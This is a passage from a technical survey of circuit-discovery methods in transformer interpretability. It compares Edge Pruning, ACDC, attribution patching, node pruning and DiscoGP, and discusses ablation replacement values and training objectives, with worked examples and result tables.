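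Another argument for training masks is that it scales better to large models. The number of steps in ACDC grows with the number of edges, which is about 3.9 million in a 13-billion-parameter model. Training a mask takes a fixed number of steps, and software for spreading training over many GPUs already existed. Finally, the optimiser isn't tied to the goals of compression, so researchers can change the loss, the replacement value or the unit being masked and keep the rest.

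### What each node reads

In an ordinary transformer, all the heads in a layer read the same running sum, the residual stream. Edge Pruning gives every node a sum of its own. Let y_j be the output of an earlier node j in the masked network, and ỹ_j its output when the full model runs on the counterfactual prompt. Node i then reads

Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j ], summed over all earlier nodes j,

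where z_ji is the gate on the edge from j to i. The token embeddings count as one of the earlier nodes.

For example, one entry of the output vector of an earlier head A might be 2.0 on the normal prompt and −1.0 on the counterfactual one, while the same entry for another earlier head B is 0.5 and 0.3. A node whose gates are 0.25 for A and 1 for B receives 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.5 = 0.25. Another node in the same layer, with gates of 1 for A and 0 for B, receives 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3. In the full model, both would receive 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

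Masking edges takes more memory than masking nodes. Because the two nodes read different sums, the network can no longer add each output to a shared total and discard it. It has to store every earlier output separately and compute a new sum from them at each node.

With edge gates alone, training stalled at low sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node's output. An edge counts as open only if both its own gate and its source node's gate are open. Closing a node gate removes every edge that leaves the node, roughly 200 on average in GPT-2 Small. CoFi's layer gates had solved a similar problem. According to the main text, the size penalty applies only to edges, but the appendix also lists target sparsities for nodes, such as 72% on IOI, so anyone reproducing the method may need to check the code.

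The runs on GPT-2 Small take 3,000 steps. The sparsity target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 steps and can end as high as 110%, because the sparsity reached usually falls short of the target. The target is therefore a setting to tune, and the final mask determines the size of the circuit.

To round the gates, Bhaskar and colleagues use the average of all the gates as the share of edges to keep, then search for the threshold that keeps that share. If four gates end at 1, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, their average is 0.5, so two edges should stay, and any threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 keeps two. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have kept only one. The thresholds they found usually lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and a user who wants a circuit of an exact size can choose a different one.

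### Comparison with ACDC and attribution patching

Earlier studies had tested circuits on the same examples they used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues tested theirs on held-out examples, over 36,000 of them for IOI. They ran GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than, on a pronoun task ("So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", followed by "he") and on two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and one with 30.

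On the single-template IOI and pronoun tasks, all three methods did about equally well until the circuits became very sparse. On Greater-Than and the 30-template IOI, Edge Pruning was clearly more faithful. Its IOI circuit at 98.8% sparsity matched ACDC's at 96.8%, with less than 40% as many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges separately is good enough when a task has only one template or two possible answers.

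The next comparison fixes the sparsity of the IOI circuits at about 96.6%, which leaves roughly 1,100 edges, and varies the number of training examples. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the full model and the running time on one H100 GPU:

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | Too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
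| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of about 0.69, and only Edge Pruning does better than that here. Its running time hardly changes with dataset size because its 3,000 steps of 32 examples each cover at most 96,000 examples. Edge Pruning is also faster than attribution patching at 100,000 examples, but this matters little in practice because attribution patching gains nothing from the extra examples. With 200 examples, attribution patching is about 130 times faster than Edge Pruning.

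Bhaskar and colleagues left an obvious competitor, subnetwork probing, out of their comparison because, they said, it had done much worse than ACDC in Conmy and colleagues' experiments. That overstates the earlier result. Conmy and colleagues described ACDC as competitive with the gradient-based methods. ACDC recovered the known circuit best on IOI, Greater-Than and one compiled program, but they warned that it was not robust and failed in some settings.

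The omission matters because the adapted subnetwork probe already had hard concrete gates, counterfactual activations and a KL loss. It differed from Edge Pruning mainly in masking nodes and using a fixed penalty, so comparing the two would have shown how much of the improvement came from masking edges. The table shows that a learned mask can beat greedy search and a linear estimate, but not that masking edges is the reason.

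Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether the edges in a circuit matter to the original model. They removed each edge from the circuit, then from the full model, and measured the change in output both times. The two changes were almost proportional, so edges that were important to the model were also important to the circuit. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not to the model, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. This test gives better evidence than faithfulness alone, but it can't reveal edges that the model uses and the circuit leaves out.

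### Programs with a known circuit

For most behaviours nobody knows the right circuit. It is known for models built with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, because the program determines which edges the network uses. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two such programs, one that reverses a list and one that gives the proportion of x's seen so far at each position. It recovered both circuits perfectly.

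The test is fairly easy because removed edges were set to zero, as in Conmy and colleagues' runs. With zeros, ACDC also recovers both circuits perfectly at any threshold, though it did poorly on both with counterfactual activations. The list-reversing program also needed some tuning, since the penalty easily ended up too weak or too strong until Bhaskar and colleagues increased the number of training steps to 6,000. Success on compiled programs shows that the optimiser can find the right answer in a tiny, clean network, but it doesn't show whether Edge Pruning works better than ACDC.

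### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

To test the method on a larger model, Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained for programming and over 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They prompted the model with either an instruction or three solved examples, and looked for a circuit in each case to see whether the model uses the same mechanism for both.

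| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within 3 points of the full model on the kind of prompt used to find it. The two circuits share 653 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share less than one on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a common mechanism explains much of the behaviour under both prompts. The overlap supports this, but performance drops by up to 15 points when a circuit runs on the other kind of prompt, which suggests that each circuit also needs parts of its own.

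Accuracy makes the circuits look closer to the model than they are. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 90% of the problems, and the examples circuit did so on 91.25%. In some of the remaining cases, the circuit was right where the model was wrong, so the accuracy figures hide those disagreements.

Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The result was still too large to interpret in full, but Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted one small region with two heads. The first head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it. The second attends from a value to the operator before it and takes the first head's output as input. Together they might evaluate an expression such as "True and False". The same attention pattern appears when the left-hand side is a long bracketed expression, so Bhaskar and colleagues speculate that the model guesses the value of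 that side and checks it later, but they did not test this.

### Edges or nodes

Edges show which heads read from which. That is a large part of a mechanism, and a list of heads omits it. Masking edges can also remove one use of a head and keep another. If a head sends its output to one component that matters for IOI and to fifty that don't, a node mask has to keep all 51 connections or none.

A circuit with few edges can still involve most of the network. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran Edge Pruning on IOI and counted the nodes that remained. With about 95% of the edges removed, the circuit still contained all 12 of GPT-2 Small's MLPs and 82 of its 144 heads, compared with 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

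Masking edges also makes it hard to study the inside of a component. Haider and colleagues wanted to mask single neurons, and their method has about 55,000 gates in GPT-2 Small. That many nodes could form around 1.5 billion pairs, far too many to mask, so they went back to masking nodes, with gates on whole attention and MLP blocks, on heads and on individual neurons. As in CoFi, closing a block closes everything inside it. The hard concrete gates mix normal and counterfactual activations, and the objective combines the KL divergence with a term that rewards correct answers.

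Node gates don't require separate sums, so the memory needed falls from 33 GB for Edge Pruning to 6 GB, and training takes 6 minutes instead of 46. The method also runs on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. On GPT-2 Small, it compares with Edge Pruning as follows:

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Edges removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 |
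| | Node pruning | 76% | 50% | 93.7% | 0.466 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 |
| | Node pruning | 78% | 75% | 94.7% | 0.337 |
| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 75% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 |
| | Node pruning | 94% | 50% | 99.2% | 0.048 |

The edge counts for node pruning assume that all remaining nodes are connected to one another, which is the assumption least favourable to node pruning. On Greater-Than, node pruning is clearly the better choice because it needs only nine heads and is almost as faithful. On the other two tasks, it removes more nodes but reproduces the model's predictions much less closely, so it is not just finding a more compact version of the same circuit.

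The IOI circuit is also odd because node pruning removed every head in layer 8. In the hand-made circuit, that layer contains two of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The pruned circuit still answers 95.8% of the prompts correctly, so either other heads do this job or the circuit solves the task differently from the full model.

Haider and colleagues concede that their masks do not show which nodes exchange information. They suggest pruning the edges between the surviving nodes afterwards, which takes little compute because few nodes are left. On IOI, this raised the share of removed edges from 93.4% to 97.1%, with a KL divergence of 0.63. Pruning nodes first saves memory, but the edge-pruning step cannot restore edges that were removed with their nodes.

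### Attribution first, then a mask

Another way to save time is to eliminate some edges with a faster method first. Bhaskar and colleagues had proposed this, and Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They score every edge with attribution patching, discard those with very low scores, and use the remaining scores as starting values for the gates. They then run Edge Pruning on the remaining edges.

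On IOI at 94% sparsity, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was practically the same, at 0.188 and 0.190. Agreement with the hand-made circuit fell slightly, from 0.772 to 0.759, but was still well above attribution patching's 0.698.

The threshold for the first stage has to be generous. The four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name work by influencing other heads, and they get low scores individually. Attribution patching loses some of them when used alone to find a sparse circuit. The hybrid kept all four because its first stage removed only the least promising edges. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one small model and did not tune the threshold. We therefore don't know how generous it must be on a task without a known circuit, which is the case where a user would need to know.

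### Gates without noise

Hard concrete gates are not the only way to train a mask. *Continuous sparsification*, which also comes from work on pruning, replaces the random gate with a deterministic one:

z = sigmoid(β s),

where training adjusts s and a schedule raises β. At β = 1, a score of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.62 and a score of −0.5 gives 0.38. At β = 10, the gates are 0.993 and 0.007. The gate thus hardens into a switch during training, and at the end a component stays if its score is positive. The penalty is the sum of the gates, which equals the number of open ones once they have all reached 0 or 1.

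*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) applied learned masks to the individual activations of a 58-million-parameter model trained to edit strings, with operations such as copying, reversing and swapping. The researchers also compiled four of these operations into models with Tracr, and the method found exactly the right neurons in each. In the trained model, the circuits for operations on a single string scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 means identical output. Unlike Edge Pruning, the method replaces removed activations with zeros or averages.

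Without the noise, the network in the last training steps is nearly the same as the final circuit, provided β has risen far enough. But the noise is what pushes hard concrete gates away from middle values, so here the β schedule has to do that instead. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sigmoid, but without the rising β, and keeps the components with the highest gates. It mixes in random noise instead of counterfactual activations. Nobody has yet compared these variants with everything else held equal, so there is little basis for preferring one.

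### Where learned masks stand on the benchmark

Until 2025, most papers chose their own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. If m is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one, a circuit C taken from a network N has a faithfulness of

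f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 4, the empty one −2 and the circuit 2.5, then f = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark computes two averages over circuit size. The circuit performance ratio averages f, so it rewards including parts that help the model answer correctly. The circuit-model distance averages the gap between f and 1, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. The second measure is better suited to explaining the model, because an explanation should also cover the model's mistakes.

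The learned-mask method in the original benchmark is uniform gradient sampling, which also trains gates on edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later added a version of Edge Pruning that starts from attribution scores. The table gives circuit-model distances, where 0 is best, for the three settings where all these methods ran. Integrated gradients improve attribution patching by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

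| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Edge Pruning started from attribution | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
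| Average of Edge Pruning and three attribution methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On this evidence, learned masks are about as good as the best attribution methods. Mueller and colleagues rank attribution with integrated gradients first on average. Uniform gradient sampling needed too much memory for the larger models. The result also weakens the argument that masks do better because they consider edges jointly, since uniform gradient sampling does this and did not come first. Measuring the exact effect of each edge separately did poorly on Qwen, which fits that argument, but Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples.

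These near-ties are hard to reconcile with the large gap that Bhaskar and colleagues found. The results differ partly because they compared predictions over the whole vocabulary, while the benchmark compares two answers. The benchmark's averaging over circuit size probably matters too. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 3% of the edges and everything with more would score about 0.03, the same as the leading methods on GPT-2. Edge Pruning's advantage was at 3.4% of the edges, so the benchmark gives almost no weight to the range where the method is supposed to excel.

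Other results fit this explanation. At 94% sparsity on IOI, Gu and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.13 for attribution patching and 3.48 for Edge Pruning. At 96.7%, Haider and colleagues found that the logit difference for attribution patching had fallen to −0.18, so its circuit slightly favoured the wrong name.

Node methods rank low partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges as part of the circuit, so a circuit made of whole nodes can't be as sparse as one made of edges. This is fair if the aim is to describe connections, but the ranking is a poor measure of how well a method picks out the important heads.

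The average of four methods has the highest circuit performance ratio on GPT-2, at 2.43 against 1.85 for attribution with integrated gradients. A ratio above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the result shows how well the method finds helpful parts rather than how closely it matches the model. Arad and colleagues see no overall winner because the ranking depends on the measure.

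A later comparison looks much worse for learned masks. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) masked the nodes of each circuit and left the rest of the model running. On IOI in GPT-2, this cut accuracy by 71% for circuits found by activation patching, which measures each node's effect directly, and by 96% for circuits found by their own method, which also trains a mask. Masking the nodes found by a version of Edge Pruning that they had adapted to nodes did not reduce accuracy at all, and neither did masking randomly chosen nodes.

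The test measures whether the model can work without the circuit, whereas Edge Pruning trains a circuit to work without the rest of the model. If the model has backup components, both could be true. The adapted baseline may also be unreliable. In both Llama and Qwen, it returned circuits with the same average size and scores for IOI as for an unrelated acronym task, which suggests that its masks hardly depended on the task.

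## What should stand in for a removed part

When a gate closes, another value must replace the component's output. Zero suits compression, because a deleted part outputs nothing and further training can repair any disruption to later layers. In circuit discovery the weights stay frozen, so the later layers can't adapt to the replacement, and zero may be an input they never received in training.

Suppose one entry of a head's output is 5.0 on some prompts and 5.4 on others. Only the difference of 0.4 carries information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with a value of about 5 always present. Setting the head's output to zero also removes the 5, so performance may drop for reasons that have little to do with the lost information.

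Zero is also an arbitrary reference point. The same network could store the 5 in the layer's bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds on every input, and the head would then output 0.0 or 0.4. Both versions compute the same function, but zeroing the head disrupts the original far more. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its value on another prompt, has the same effect in both.

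### What each replacement tests

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which ablation can lower performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers need, and only this effect indicates how much the component matters. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may be inconsistent with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

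| Replacement | Depends on the current prompt? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | Can the model manage if this part adds nothing? |
| Mean over the task's prompts | No | Can it manage with this part's usual output? |
| Output on a random other prompt | No | Can it manage with output that belongs to a different prompt? |
| Optimal constant | No | How well can it do with no information from this part about the prompt? |
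| Counterfactual activation | Yes | Does this part carry the difference between the two prompts? |

The optimal constant is Li and Janson's own proposal. For each component they look for the value

a* = argmin over a of E_x [ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ],

where M(x) is the full model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss such as the KL divergence. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. Like DiffMask's learned baseline, it is the same for every prompt, so it cannot supply the answer to a particular one.

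No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. Picking a value at random, for instance, gives the average of the losses from the individual values, which is never below the smallest of them. If one value gives a loss of 0.3 and another 0.5, choosing between them with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.4. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

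By this measure, most of the damage from zero ablation is spoofing. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP of GPT-2 Small on IOI. For the median component, replacing the activation with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using a random prompt's activation, 33% as much as using the mean and 89% as much as using a counterfactual activation. The choice of replacement also changed how components ranked by importance. The ranking from optimal constants had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from counterfactuals, 0.83 with the one from means and 0.59 with the one from zeros.

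Learned masks suit optimal constants because the constants can train along with the gates. ACDC and attribution patching cannot use optimal constants in their search, since the best constants depend on which other components are missing. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, Li and Janson obtained a KL divergence 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactuals, and 62% lower than with means. Some of that gain may come from the trainable numbers that the constants add to the circuit. On Greater-Than, 99 is a valid ending for almost every prompt, so a constant that raises the probability of late years would give valid answers without any information about the start year. Matching the model's whole distribution limits this shortcut but may not remove it.

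Li and Janson compared learned circuits with hand-made ones. With optimal constants as replacements, the best learned circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made one on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other replacements they tried, learned circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson think it more likely that spoofing inflated the hand-made circuits' losses than that the people who built them, who had studied the mechanisms closely, missed most of what matters.

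### Zeros against counterfactuals in ACDC's tests

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and their adapted subnetwork probe with either zeros or counterfactual activations in place of the removed parts. They varied the circuit size and compared the edges each method kept with those of a reference circuit. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of correct edges found against wrong edges included, where 1 means perfect recovery. Besides IOI and Greater-Than, they used a task called Docstring, in which a four-layer model fills in the right variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two rows show results for the compiled Tracr programs.

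| Task | Probe, counterfactual | Probe, zeros | ACDC, counterfactual | ACDC, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.937 | 0.428 | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, list reversal | 0.193 | 0.801 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The first three rows use KL divergence. The Tracr rows use the squared distance between outputs because those models do not output probabilities. The table omits the gradient ranking because its published scores are almost the same in both conditions, even though its formula depends on the replacement.

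Replacing removed parts with zeros ruined the probe's results on the three trained models and also hurt ACDC's. A method that yields few distinct circuit sizes can score below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, without preferring wrong edges, because Conmy and colleagues join the measured points in the least favourable way. Further evidence against zeros comes from a Docstring comparison that does not depend on the reference circuit. When ACDC was set to preserve the logit difference, zeros gave a circuit of 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35, while counterfactuals at the same threshold gave 98 edges and 0.67.

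The induction task, which requires a model to continue a sequence it has already seen once, gave the opposite result, and all the methods generally reached a lower loss with zeros. Conmy and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest that zeros may disable components that work against the task. Zeros also gave a lower loss in a network with scrambled weights, which has no induction mechanism to find, so a low loss with zeros is weak evidence of a real circuit.

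Replacing a removed part with zeros can fail on trained models and still work on compiled ones because zero means something different in each. Tracr gives each variable of a program its own place in the residual stream, so a zero there means that nothing has written to it. Compiled models are also not trained, so they have no learned offsets, like the 5 in the earlier example, that later layers depend on. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

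Counterfactuals have a separate problem with compiled programs. To reverse a list, the network must work out which position to read from, and this depends on the positions, not the items. Another list of the same length gives the same activations for this step, so swapping them in changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues found no component that depends only on position until they randomised the positional information in the counterfactual inputs. Their set-up for the Tracr tasks includes this fix, so the low scores in the table probably have another cause too.

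The reference circuits are also less certain for the trained models than for the Tracr models. Researchers found them by hand, largely by replacing activations with those from other prompts, or with averages over such prompts. A method that uses counterfactuals therefore has an advantage in reproducing these circuits.

Turning these findings into lists of edges required further guesses. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections that would have made up more than half of the circuit. Their 37-edge Docstring reference favours the wrong variable names, with an average logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model.

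A drop from 0.806 to 0.163 on Greater-Than is probably too large for these flaws to explain. But the comparison is limited because the correct circuit is known for certain only in networks that were not produced by training. For trained networks, the reference circuit depends partly on the kind of replacement being tested.

### What a counterfactual leaves running

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used counterfactual prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. In both the original and the counterfactual prompt, the next word should be a name. Any component that detects this will have much the same activation on both, so opening or closing its gate hardly changes the output, and the L0 penalty closes it.

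When a removed component's output is replaced with its output on a similar prompt that has different names, the component is outside the circuit but still running, so the model still predicts a name. A circuit found this way can explain how GPT-2 chooses among names but not why it predicts a name at all. In the Greater-Than task, the prompts share the century and the sentence, so the circuit covers the comparison of years but not the prediction that two digits come next.

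A circuit found with one counterfactual prompt may explain only part of the behaviour, and a different counterfactual can expose the missing part. To study why the model expects a name, for example, a researcher could use a second prompt that calls for a place. But finding good pairs takes ingenuity. Li and Janson point out that the two prompts usually have to match at all but a few tokens, and that for some behaviours a suitable pair may not exist.

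Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that counterfactuals remove very little. They measured the cosine similarity between the normal activation on each edge and its replacement, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. On IOI the average was 0.996 for counterfactuals, 0.943 for means and 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that edges outside a circuit may still pass on much information about the task.

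The similarity figures confirm that counterfactuals leave most of each activation in place, but not that what remains helps the model choose the right name. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.996 differ by a vector about 9% as long as either of them. A small difference is expected when only the names change, and it may contain everything that distinguishes the names. The similarity of 0.597 for an unrelated sentence shows how much of an activation is common to all kinds of text, and replacing the activation with zeros deletes that part too.

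### DiscoGP: a circuit that has to run alone

In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that circuits are rarely worth finding unless they can work on their own. They look for a "sheaf", a subset of a model's edges and weights that preserves a behaviour when everything else is set to zero. Their method, DiscoGP, puts a gate on every edge and on every weight inside the heads and MLPs.

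As in the masks of Csordás and colleagues, every sampled gate is exactly 0 or 1, so the network never runs with a half-open gate. The objective has three terms:

loss = fidelity + λ_c × completeness + λ_s × sparsity.

- Fidelity is the negative log probability that the circuit gives to the full model's top answer.
- Completeness applies to the complement, which is the network made of everything the masks removed. The term is lowest when the complement gives all candidate answers the same probability. With two names, a 50–50 split costs 0.69 and a 90–10 split costs 1.20.
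- Sparsity adds the average openness of the weight gates to that of the edge gates.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on IOI by deleting everything outside each circuit. Choosing between the two names at random would give 50%:

| Method | Circuit accuracy | Complement accuracy | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% | 100% | 2.45% |
| Edge attribution patching | 58.3% | 55.2% | 100% | 3.48% |
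| Edge masks only | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 2.97% |
| Weight masks only | 98.4% | 57.5% | 1.87% | 100% |
| DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% | 1.79% | 2.03% |

On six tasks that test grammatical agreement, such as choosing "sketch" over "sketches" after "this", DiscoGP was 95% to 99.7% accurate with under 2% of the weights and at most 6.2% of the edges. On factual prompts such as "The capital city of Canada is", its accuracy averaged 93.1%, while ACDC and attribution patching scored about 1%.

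A small part of GPT-2 can evidently do these tasks with the rest deleted. ACDC's failure is less informative, because ACDC selected its edges with counterfactual activations in place of the others, and the test then removed those activations. The failure does show that an ACDC circuit doesn't work on its own, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

The completeness test does little to distinguish the methods. Even the complement of ACDC's circuit performs at chance, although that circuit cannot do the task either. Deleting a component that the model needs for all text will make the complement fail at any task, and the completeness term may encourage the masks to include such components. A failing complement is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is specific to IOI.

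DiscoGP's IOI circuit also differs from the hand-made one in a way that fits this concern. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that it kept every MLP and more heads in the lower layers, but fewer heads in the middle and upper layers. In most layers, especially the lower ones, removing its heads from the full model hurt accuracy more than removing the hand-made circuit's heads. They infer that the hand-made circuit misses essential parts. Those parts may well be essential, but a counterfactual search leaves them out by design if they do the same thing on both prompts.

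Haider and colleagues argue that zeros and means push activations away from their normal range, so a mask may find a way to compensate instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. A counterfactual with a different right answer is also a harder test in one respect, because each omitted component that carries the changed information pushes towards the wrong answer and the circuit has to outweigh it. Zeroed components contribute nothing, but this makes the test harder in another respect, because the circuit has to supply all the general processing itself.

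When Haider and colleagues measured DiscoGP's IOI circuit over the whole vocabulary, its KL divergence from GPT-2 was 6.69, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Yu and colleagues had reported a divergence of 0.02 for DiscoGP, but only over the candidate answers. The circuit's average logit difference was 8.75, more than twice what Wang and colleagues measured for the full model. Replacing removed parts with zeros may have caused these discrepancies, but DiscoGP's training could also have contributed, because it rewards the right answer rather than a match to the full distribution. Haider and colleagues also say the comparison is limited.

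A circuit that runs alone can outperform the model it came from. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* reports that a DiscoGP circuit in the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0 identified vowels with 85.6% accuracy, while the full frozen model, with the same kind of classifier on top, reached 55.3%. Because of this gap, the circuit describes the full model's behavior poorly.

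### How to settle the choice

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits of heads and MLPs chosen by attribution patching with integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The main experiments replaced removed parts with zeros, and repeating them with means led to the same conclusions.

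This check makes it less likely that zeros alone produced the result. It does not show whether the result would hold with counterfactual replacements, which, unlike zeros and means, keep what two matched prompts share. It also covers only the removal test, because the attribution scores used to select the circuits were all computed with corrupted prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which reports several equally accurate circuits with little overlap for the same task, also uses zeros by default, so its finding applies primarily to circuits that run alone.

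A fair comparison would train the same kind of mask under each replacement, with the same objective and target size, then test every circuit under all the replacements. Most comparisons so far favour one method because they test circuits under the replacement that method used in its search. A circuit that works with both zeros and counterfactuals would be much more credible than one that works only with the replacement it was trained on, because the latter has probably adapted to that replacement.

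The comparison also needs a network trained by gradient descent whose reference circuit was not found by patching. A transformer trained under constraints that force it to follow a known program could provide one. If replacing removed parts with zeros failed there after succeeding on Tracr's compiled models, the likely cause would be that later layers had learned to depend on offsets. If it recovered the known circuit, there would be more reason to doubt the hand-made circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring.

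## What the masked model should be made to reproduce

Anyone who trains a mask has to choose what the masked network should output and what replaces the removed parts. When the goal is compression, the network should give the right answer, but a circuit should explain what the original network does, including its mistakes.

### Right answers, task scores and whole distributions

Researchers use three main targets. The first is label loss, the negative log of the probability that the masked network gives to the right answer. The second is a task score, such as the logit difference, which measures how much higher the network scores right answers than particular wrong ones. The third is the full model's output distribution, which researchers compare with the masked network's using KL divergence, without needing a right answer.

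Suppose a model is given two IOI prompts where the right name is Mary, and gets only the first right. The table gives the probabilities of "Mary", "John" and "them" for the model and for two masked versions of it, assuming no other word is possible. The last three columns are averages over the two prompts.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Label loss | Logit difference | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
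| Full model | 70%, 10%, 20% | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Mask A | 98%, 1%, 1% | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 4.58 | 1.46 |
| Mask B | 65%, 12%, 23% | 33%, 56%, 11% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.004 |

Mask A describes the model badly, even though it answers both prompts correctly and has by far the lowest label loss and the largest logit difference. It is far more confident than the model on the first prompt and doesn't make the model's mistake on the second. Mask B reproduces that mistake and does the task no better than the model does.

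The masked model has to match the full model's logit difference on each prompt. Matching the average instead of maximising it doesn't solve the problem, because a masked model with a logit difference of 0.63 on both prompts would match the average exactly and still choose Mary twice.

Some objectives mix the targets. Zheng and colleagues minimise

α KL(p‖q) − (1 − α) log q(y),

where p is the model's output, q is the masked model's, y is the right answer and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This is lowest when q equals α times p, with the remaining 1 − α of the probability added to the right answer. With α at 0.5, the ideal output on the second prompt is 65% Mary, 30% John and 5% "them". Even a perfect mask would therefore correct the model's mistake.

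### Over-optimised scores and missing heads

Conmy and colleagues ran their methods with task scores as well as KL divergence. On their IOI prompts, the full model has a logit difference of 4.11, or odds of about 61 to 1 in favour of the right name. When they maximised the logit difference, some circuits reached over 15, or odds of more than three million to one. This happened only in circuits without a large number of edges. They call such scores over-optimised, because the circuit does the task better than the model it should describe.

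The hand-made IOI circuit includes negative name movers, which are heads that work against the right answer. Removing one increases the logit difference, so a search that maximises this score favours leaving it out, and ACDC found none of these heads at any threshold. A mask trained on label loss has the same problem, because the loss and the L0 penalty both push a negative head's gate shut.

KL divergence penalises the removal of a negative head, because the masked model becomes more confident than the original. But the penalty is small when the model is already confident. If only the two names are counted, raising the logit difference from 4.11 to 5.11 gives a KL divergence of about 0.006, and lowering it to 3.11 gives about 0.011. ACDC's main IOI run used a threshold of 0.0575 and missed the negative heads. A run with a threshold of about 0.004 found them, but it kept 443 edges and included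 some heads that are not in the hand-made circuit.

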